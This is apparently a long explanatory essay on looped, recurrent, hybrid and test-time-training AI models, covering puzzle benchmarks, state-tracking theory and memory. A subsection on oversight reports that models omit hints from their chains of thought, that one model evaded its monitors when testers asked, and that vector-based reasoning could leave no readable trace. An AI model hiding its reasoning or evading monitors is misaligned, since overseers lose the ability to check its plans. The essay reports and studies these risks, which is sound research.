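Repeating layers has produced its most striking results in very small models that only solve puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence released in June 2025, has two parts that take turns updating their vectors, one quickly and one slowly. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published that October, replaces both parts with a single two-layer network.

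TRM keeps one set of vectors for its current answer and another for its reasoning. It recomputes the reasoning six times, using the puzzle and the current answer, then updates the answer once, and repeats this cycle many times (*Resample the Answer*, 2026). Liu (2026) presents a newer model of the same kind, InfiLoop, in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*.

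The table gives the scores developers reported for their own models on hard Sudoku puzzles and on two versions of ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of colored grids. The scores in brackets are from ARC Prize, which tested the same models on puzzles it keeps private.

| Model | Weights | Sudoku-Extreme | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 40.3% (32%) | 5.0% (2%) |
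| TRM | 7 million | 87.4% | 44.6% (40%) | 7.8% (6%) |
| InfiLoop | 7 million | 97.9% | – | 13.6% |

TRM's Sudoku score comes from an even smaller version without attention. On ARC-AGI-1, both 2025 models outscored several language models of the time that were thousands of times larger.

In August 2025, ARC Prize tested HRM's components to see which ones made it work. Replacing the two-part design with an ordinary transformer of similar size changed the score by only about five percentage points. The outer loop, which feeds the model's answer back in to be improved, mattered far more. One round of refinement added 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled the score. TRM supports the same conclusion, because it dropped the hierarchy and did better.

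Another of ARC Prize's tests shows why these scores reveal little about general models. HRM trains on the example pairs from the puzzles it will be tested on, and learns a separate label for each puzzle. When ARC Prize trained it on those puzzles alone, without the hundreds of others in its training set, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full version. Much of HRM's score therefore comes from training on the test puzzles' examples, and neither HRM nor TRM can attempt a new puzzle without more training. This also makes them expensive for their size, at $1.48 per puzzle for HRM and $1.76 for TRM.

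Sudoku is an even more favorable case. The grid size and rules never change, and a short conventional program can solve any puzzle almost instantly. A small network trained only on Sudoku can beat a language model that has rarely practiced it, but this doesn't show that the small network's design would be better at writing software or answering questions.

### The system that was "11 times" cheaper

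Pathway's BDH-CQ is a latent reasoning system that avoids one weakness of HRM and TRM. According to Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, it learns the rule of a new puzzle from the examples given, without changing its weights. It then works on the answer in vectors, over repeated rounds. With 150 million weights, it solved 29.5% of ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles at a calculated cost of $0.0007 each. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reported in August 2026 that the system cost up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model.

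The OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna at low reasoning effort, was the more accurate of the two, solving 34.2%. ARC Prize listed its cost at $0.04 per puzzle, which would make BDH-CQ 57 times cheaper. OpenAI had just cut Luna's price by 80%, to about $0.008 per puzzle, which gives the factor of 11. But BDH-CQ's cost is an estimate of chip rental, while Luna's is a retail price that has to cover OpenAI's other expenses. Elsewhere, Engdahl and colleagues list a cost of $0.00265 for a BDH-CQ run with the same score, which would reduce the factor to three.

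More latent thinking helped BDH-CQ, whose score rose from 21% at low effort to 27% at medium and 29.5% at high. But it also had its own length limit. After seeing examples with two to four colored bars, it could nearly always sort up to five bars by height, but it could sort eight only one time in 24. Adding an example with eight bars raised this to 13 in 24, so part of the difficulty was working out how the rule extends to more bars.

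BDH-CQ is better evidence than HRM for latent reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, but it trained mostly on ARC-style grids and has no published results on language. Pathway keeps the exact design secret. It says versions with up to 600 billion weights improve with size about as transformers do, but it gives no scores for them.

### Stuck near the right answer

Repeating a computation helps only if each round moves toward the right answer. In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied when this happens by testing four kinds of looped model on Sudoku, mazes, arithmetic puzzles and ARC-AGI-1. They started each model from many slightly different vectors on the same puzzle and counted how many loops it took to settle on an answer.

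On easy puzzles, neighboring starting points took about equally long. On hard ones, a tiny change in the starting point could make the time many times longer, and a map of the times had the endlessly detailed borders of a fractal. When the researchers translated the slow models' vectors back into grids, they found that the models had spent a long time on answers that were almost right, such as a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit or a maze path that led to a dead end.

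These were mostly delays, not permanent failures. To find their cause, Lai and colleagues trained a small looped transformer to solve eight equations with eight unknowns. Early in training, the model quickly settled on the nearest wrong answer. After about 150,000 training steps, it no longer got stuck there permanently, and accuracy jumped. Wrong answers still slowed it down, so the long delays appeared when it learned to leave them.

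Lai and colleagues conclude that such slowdowns are inevitable on hard problems in modern AI models, but their evidence is narrow because it comes from small looped models solving puzzles. Still, Rance and colleagues found a similar problem in written reasoning when language models revised their own answers.

Some looped models get stuck permanently. *Energy-Based Reasoners* notes that HRM can settle on a wrong answer, and that rerunning HRM or TRM doesn't help because each always follows the same path from the same start. Liu describes another failure, "latent overthinking", in which later loops overwrite correct work. InfiLoop counters this by keeping a running summary of earlier loops and learning how much of each new update to accept, and its Sudoku results kept improving beyond 20,000 steps. The way developers connect the loops may therefore partly explain why gains in looped language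 models level off early, though a method that works on Sudoku may not work on text.

### What happens to oversight?

People can read a chain of thought, and AI companies use other models to scan these chains for signs that an agent is planning something it shouldn't. In July 2025, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this safeguard is valuable but fragile. They reasoned that a transformer can't easily carry out a long plan without leaving a written trace, because of the one-pass limit. They warned that models that reason in vectors might not need to leave one.

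One reply is that written chains were never fully reliable. In a 2025 Anthropic study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint slipped into a question in only 25% of the cases where it used the hint, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. But using a hint takes hardly any sequential work, so a model has no need to write about it. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the same year that models struggled to hide their reasoning from a monitor when the task was too hard to do without writing. The chain is therefore most useful for oversight on tasks where the model depends on it, and loops reduce the number of such tasks.

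Three loops more than doubled the length of task that Inkling's research version could do without writing out its reasoning, but only to 37 seconds. Thinking Machines Lab also reports that the reasoning it did write stayed readable, and that more loops didn't make it more prone to sabotage in tests. A model with hundreds of useful loops could behave very differently.

Astra's case is harder to interpret. OpenAI acknowledged that the model's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6's, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. In its safety overview, OpenAI said that Astra could evade its monitors when testers told it to, but that it broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. Gizmodo reported that Tomek Korbak, who helped lead the 2025 paper and now works at OpenAI, attributed the drop in monitorability to the model's greater intelligence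 and not to changes in architecture. His explanation is plausible, since a more capable model can do more in a single pass whatever its design. Testing it would require comparing two versions of the same model, one with loops and one without.

Researchers can partly read vectors. Lai and colleagues could see which wrong answer a Sudoku model's state represented because the model's output layer turns any state into a grid. After each loop of a looped language model, researchers can similarly convert its vectors into a guess at the next word, but that guess reveals much less about a plan than a written paragraph does.

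## Do models with a running state or a changing memory go further?

Looped models still rely on attention, which keeps information about every earlier token and searches it again for each new one. Doubling the length of a text therefore roughly quadruples the total computation for attention. Recurrent models instead compress all earlier tokens into a state of fixed size, which they update with each new token, so long texts take much less computation. The state also seems suited to tracking something that changes step by step, such as the order of the cups in the shell game.

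### What a fixed-size state can track

Most recurrent language models of recent years, including the state-space models, use an update rule of this form:

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

x_t is the vector for the newest token, and h_t is the state after the model reads it. The matrix A_t determines what happens to the old state, and B_t determines what the new token adds. Older recurrent networks also apply a nonlinear function to the result at every step. This function makes them good at tracking but slow to train, because step 1,000 can't begin until step 999 is finished. Without it, many steps reduce to a product of matrices, which chips can multiply in pairs, as the workers in the cup game did with swaps.

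A rule this easy to parallelize may be too simple to track much. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) examined two popular designs. In S4, A is the same matrix at every step, so 1,000 steps raise it to the thousandth power. In Mamba, A_t depends on the token but is diagonal, so it multiplies each number in the state by its own factor, and the order of the factors doesn't matter. They proved that constant-depth circuits can compute both kinds of product, which puts these models in TC0, like transformers. If the usual conjecture holds, these models can't follow five cups in one pass either.

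The experiments mostly agreed with the theorem. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal gave models increasingly long lists of rearrangements of five objects and looked for the fewest layers that could track them with over 90% accuracy. An older kind of recurrent network needed one layer at every length, while transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the lists grew. The same happened on an easier task that does fit into TC0, so the theorem may not fully explain their difficulty. S4 and Mamba never needed more layers than the transformer and often needed fewer, so their running state helped a little in practice.

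### The missing minus sign

The simplest tracking task is parity, which means determining whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The state can be a single number, h. When the model reads a zero, it leaves h unchanged, and when it reads a one, it replaces h with 1 − h. In the update rule, a one sets A to −1 and adds 1. If h starts at 0, its values after each digit of 1011 are 1, 1, 0 and 1. The final 1 is correct because the string has three ones.

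Mamba can't do this because the factors that multiply its state h always lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the factor is 0.5 and each 1 in the input adds 1 to h. On a string of 1s, h goes through 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 as it approaches 2, and with a limited number of bits, these values soon round to the same number. If the factor is exactly 1, h counts the 1s, but this works only until the count is too large for the available bits.

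In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) proved that every model with this kind of update rule and finite precision fails at parity on long strings if its matrices have only non-negative real eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector that stays on the same line, and a negative one also reverses the vector. They fix the problem by replacing a factor s with 2s − 1, which ranges from −1 to 1 and takes no extra computation. They trained models on strings of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 40 to 256. With this change, Mamba's best score rose from 0 to 1, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A transformer scored 0.02.

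Five cups need more than changes of sign, because a swap has to move information between entries of the state. A design called DeltaNet can do this with the matrix

A_t = I − β k kᵀ

where I is the matrix that leaves the state unchanged, and k is a vector of length 1 that the model computes from the token. Suppose the state lists two cups and k is (1, −1)/√2. With β = 1, the upper limit in the original design, the update replaces both entries with their average, after which nothing can tell the cups apart. With β = 2, it swaps them.

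Grazzi and colleagues found that a one-layer DeltaNet with the wider range fully learned the five-cup game when each token was a single swap. With the original range, even five layers worked only on sequences up to slightly longer than those used in training. If one token can rearrange several cups at once, the model needs several updates per token. *DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) provides them. With n updates per token, one layer can handle rearrangements that move up to n + 1 objects, and the running time of the recurrence grows in proportion to n.

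This is the clearest case so far where a change in architecture alone removes a failure. However, a transformer can also avoid that failure by writing down the order after each swap.

### Hybrids at full scale

A fixed-size state is poor at exact recall. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) gave small models a list of bits and asked for one of them. With 128 bits, the recurrent model was right 68% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, while a transformer was nearly perfect. Hybrid models mix recurrent and attention layers to get the strengths of both. In a harder test, the prompt listed some bits and five pointers to them, swapped the pointers around, and asked for the bit that one pointer ended up on. The hybrid was essentially perfect at every task size, while the recurrent model and the transformer got worse as the task grew. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid's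 accuracy fell to 57% on the largest version.

They then trained a hybrid with 7 billion weights on up to 6 trillion tokens and compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer of the same size from the Allen Institute for AI. Three quarters of the hybrid's layers use Gated DeltaNet, a version of DeltaNet whose state can also fade. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with 49% fewer training tokens. A few training settings differed, but this is still much better evidence than a comparison of unrelated models.

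| Test | Stage of training | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math (average of several tests) | Before training to reason | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Finding facts in 64,000 tokens (RULER) | Before training to reason | 70.9 | 76.9 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | After training on reasoning chains | 74.9 | 80.5 |
| AIME 2024 | After training on reasoning chains | 69.6 | 66.2 |
| AIME 2025 | After training on reasoning chains | 57.6 | 55.2 |

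The paper's headline result is a 14-point gain on the long-text test, but that version of the hybrid also used a different method of extending the context window. When both models used the same method, the gain was six points.

The hybrid scored slightly lower on AIME, the benchmark that matters most for the question of thinking time. Merrill, Li and colleagues suspect the cause is the reasoning data, which they had designed for Olmo 3. The hybrid was also numerically fragile, probably because small rounding errors in the state build up from token to token. Both problems may be fixable, but so far the hybrid learns faster from text without reasoning better at length.

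They theorize that a design able to express more kinds of computation needs less data to learn them. One of their own tests fits this badly. Negative eigenvalues decided the pointer test, but at a billion weights, hybrids with and without them did about equally well on a set of math, coding and question-answering tasks, averaging 0.669 and 0.667 bits per byte respectively (lower is better). Perhaps these tasks rarely need the kind of tracking the pointer test required, or perhaps Gated DeltaNet helps for some other reason, as they acknowledge.

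According to Merrill, Li and colleagues, the hybrid Qwen3-Next doesn't use negative eigenvalues, and neither do Kimi Linear or Qwen 3.5, which came out in 2026. So the repair can't explain why Qwen3-Next kept a running sum accurate for longer than larger attention-only models did, and a running sum doesn't depend on the order of the numbers anyway. Giving the same test to Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid would be more informative, and their developers have released the models.

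Saving memory and compute is the more obvious reason to build hybrids. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano is a hybrid even though its Mamba-2 layers stay within TC0. With 32,000 tokens of text, a full attention layer in Olmo 3's configuration stores 512 megabytes, while a Gated DeltaNet layer stores about one. A hybrid keeps some attention layers, whose memory still grows with the text, so the total saving is smaller. For reinforcement learning with answers 32,000 tokens long, Merrill, Li and colleagues estimate that generating the answers would take 73,800 chip-hours with Olmo 3 and 44,200 with the hybrid. With the slower settings they used to keep the hybrid stable, it would take 58,900.

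When each token takes less compute, a model can produce a longer chain of thought within the same compute budget, which indirectly adds some ability. Hybrids may also need fewer tokens for some problems. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves a gap of this kind between hybrids and standard transformers, without relying on an unproven conjecture about TC0.

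### A small memory with tools

Models with no full attention face a stricter limit. If a model's entire memory holds b bits, it can be in at most 2^b states after reading a question, so it can reliably give at most 2^b different answers. Adding two n-digit numbers has more than 10^n possible answers, so any fixed memory is too small once the numbers are long enough. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) proved a general version of this limit and showed that a chain of thought doesn't help, because the model has to read the chain back into the same small state.

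By this count, the state of one layer in Olmo Hybrid has room for a sum of more than two million digits. In practice, models fail on much shorter sums, presumably because training doesn't teach them to use the space that well.

Malach and colleagues then gave the models a tool for reading the text with pointers that they could move one token at a time. Mamba learned from worked sums of up to five digits and then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. Transformers trained on the same examples failed to extend the method to longer numbers. Mamba also learned to multiply numbers of up to ten digits by one- or two-digit numbers, and then did the same with 1,000-digit numbers. It did less well on the Tower of Hanoi, where, after training with eight disks, it reached 49% accuracy with 12 disks in the best of ten runs.

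The training examples spelled out every step of the algorithms, so these models didn't discover them. A more realistic test used programs split into many files, all with the same kind of bug. Models with 1.4 billion weights learned from the recorded work of a coding agent on programs of up to 16 files. The transformer did better on small programs, but Mamba did better on programs larger than any in training. When the models had to read all the files at once and then write all the changes, Mamba failed on the large programs. The tool therefore has to be available throughout the task. MAKER's software played a similar role in the million-move Tower of Hanoi.

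### Memories that learn as they read

All the states described so far disappear when the text ends. Some researchers want a model's memory to work more like training, and DeltaNet is already a simple example. Its state is a matrix H that should return a value v when the model looks up a key k. Siems and colleagues explain that each update is one step of gradient descent on the error ½‖Hᵀk − v‖². In each step, the layer looks up what it has stored under k, compares that with v, and corrects a fraction β of the difference.

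Test-time training, which Yu Sun and colleagues applied to language models in 2024, replaces the matrix with the weights of a small network and trains that network while the model reads. Google's Titans, from late 2024, uses a deeper memory network that changes most when it predicts the text badly. Nested learning, which Google presented in November 2025, uses parts that update at different speeds, so the fast parts can follow the current text while the slow ones retain information for longer. The models in these papers had at most about 1.3 billion weights.

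In December 2025, Arnuv Tandon and colleagues reported a somewhat larger test, of a model with 3 billion weights that keeps training some of its layers on the text it is reading. Up to 128,000 tokens, it gained as much from longer context as a transformer with full attention, and at that length it ran 2.7 times as fast. But full attention was far better at finding a particular string in the text. Compressing text by gradient descent, like compressing it in other ways, keeps the gist but loses details.

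Pathway's BDH-CQ, the small system that solves colored-grid puzzles, also updates a memory as it reads the examples. Engdahl and colleagues tested this memory by inventing a new color code for each puzzle. The system applied the code correctly in all 96 cases, which required it to remember between two and eight colors. It was less reliable with other rules. On one set of copying puzzles with three grids each, it got about two thirds of the grids right but completed all three in only two puzzles out of ten.

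Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, told Lorica (2026) in *What Comes After Transformers?* that transformers are "naturally ill-suited" to learning from experience, and that retrieval and context were bottlenecks. The published tests don't show that BDH-CQ overcomes this. Its memory changes during use, but its weights stay fixed, and the tests measure what it learns within one puzzle, with nothing to carry over to the next.

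### Changing the weights for each question

Changing the weights doesn't guarantee a lasting memory either. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (Song, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes QueST, a method in which a model given a question writes five similar problems with solutions and trains on them before it answers. The training adjusts a small set of added weights, usually for ten steps, and starts over for the next question.

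QueST raised the average score on seven math benchmarks by about 6 to 7 percentage points for each of six models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Each model learns only from its own output. The gains fit the earlier evidence that small models often have abilities they don't use reliably.

The starting scores make me cautious about the size of the effect, though. Before any update, Qwen3-8B averaged 25%, well below the 37% of the smaller Qwen3-4B, so something about the test conditions was probably holding it back, and the extra training may have partly fixed that. Song and colleagues also switched off the Qwen3 models' thinking mode. On AIME 2024, QueST raised Qwen3-4B's score from four problems out of 30 to six (13% to 20%), whereas Qwen's developers had reported more than 70% with thinking on. Whether these updates add anything to a long chain of thought is still untested.

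Permanent updates are harder. New training can overwrite old abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A company that serves millions of people with one set of weights also can't easily let each customer change them. And a model learns surprisingly little from a small amount of text. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, calls this kind of learning "highly data-inefficient" and proposes expanding a small collection of documents into a much larger body of synthetic text.

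Zitong Yang, Neil Band and colleagues tested that idea in 2024, in one of the few experiments to compare learning with looking things up. They expanded 1.3 million tokens of books and articles into 455 million and trained Llama 3 8B on the result. Its accuracy on questions about the original texts, without access to them, rose from 39% to 56%. The model without this extra training reached 60% when software fetched relevant passages for it, and the trained model reached 63% with the same help. Looking things up was more accurate than training and took far less computation, although the training still added a little.

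### Are notes enough?

Most agents in use today work around these limits without a new architecture. They keep a long context, summarize it when it fills up, and save notes to files that they can read later. Notes have three advantages that changes to the weights lack. They take effect at once, people can read, correct or delete them, and they still work when a company replaces the model.

Notes lose information. In ARC Prize's games, GPT-6 Astra did much worse with only its own notes than when the system preserved its earlier reasoning. This is probably the best evidence from 2026 that notes are inadequate, but keeping a fuller record of the same session fixed the problem without updating the model's weights.

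The stronger argument for learning concerns skills that are hard to put into words. A video editor who has worked for Patel for six months could write down some of what Patel likes, but a newcomer with that list wouldn't be as good. The overcrowded graphic that Claude Fable 5.1 made for Epoch AI shows a similar weakness in learning from examples in the context window. It doesn't show that training on the same examples would have worked. Yang's results on small collections suggest it might not have, because there were so few examples.

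No published experiment from 2026 seems to have given one model the same months of feedback on a job, once as notes and once as weight updates, and then compared its later work. Without such a comparison, it is a reasonable guess that agents need changing weights to learn tacit skills. For facts and the state of a project, the existing evidence favors keeping a good record outside the model.
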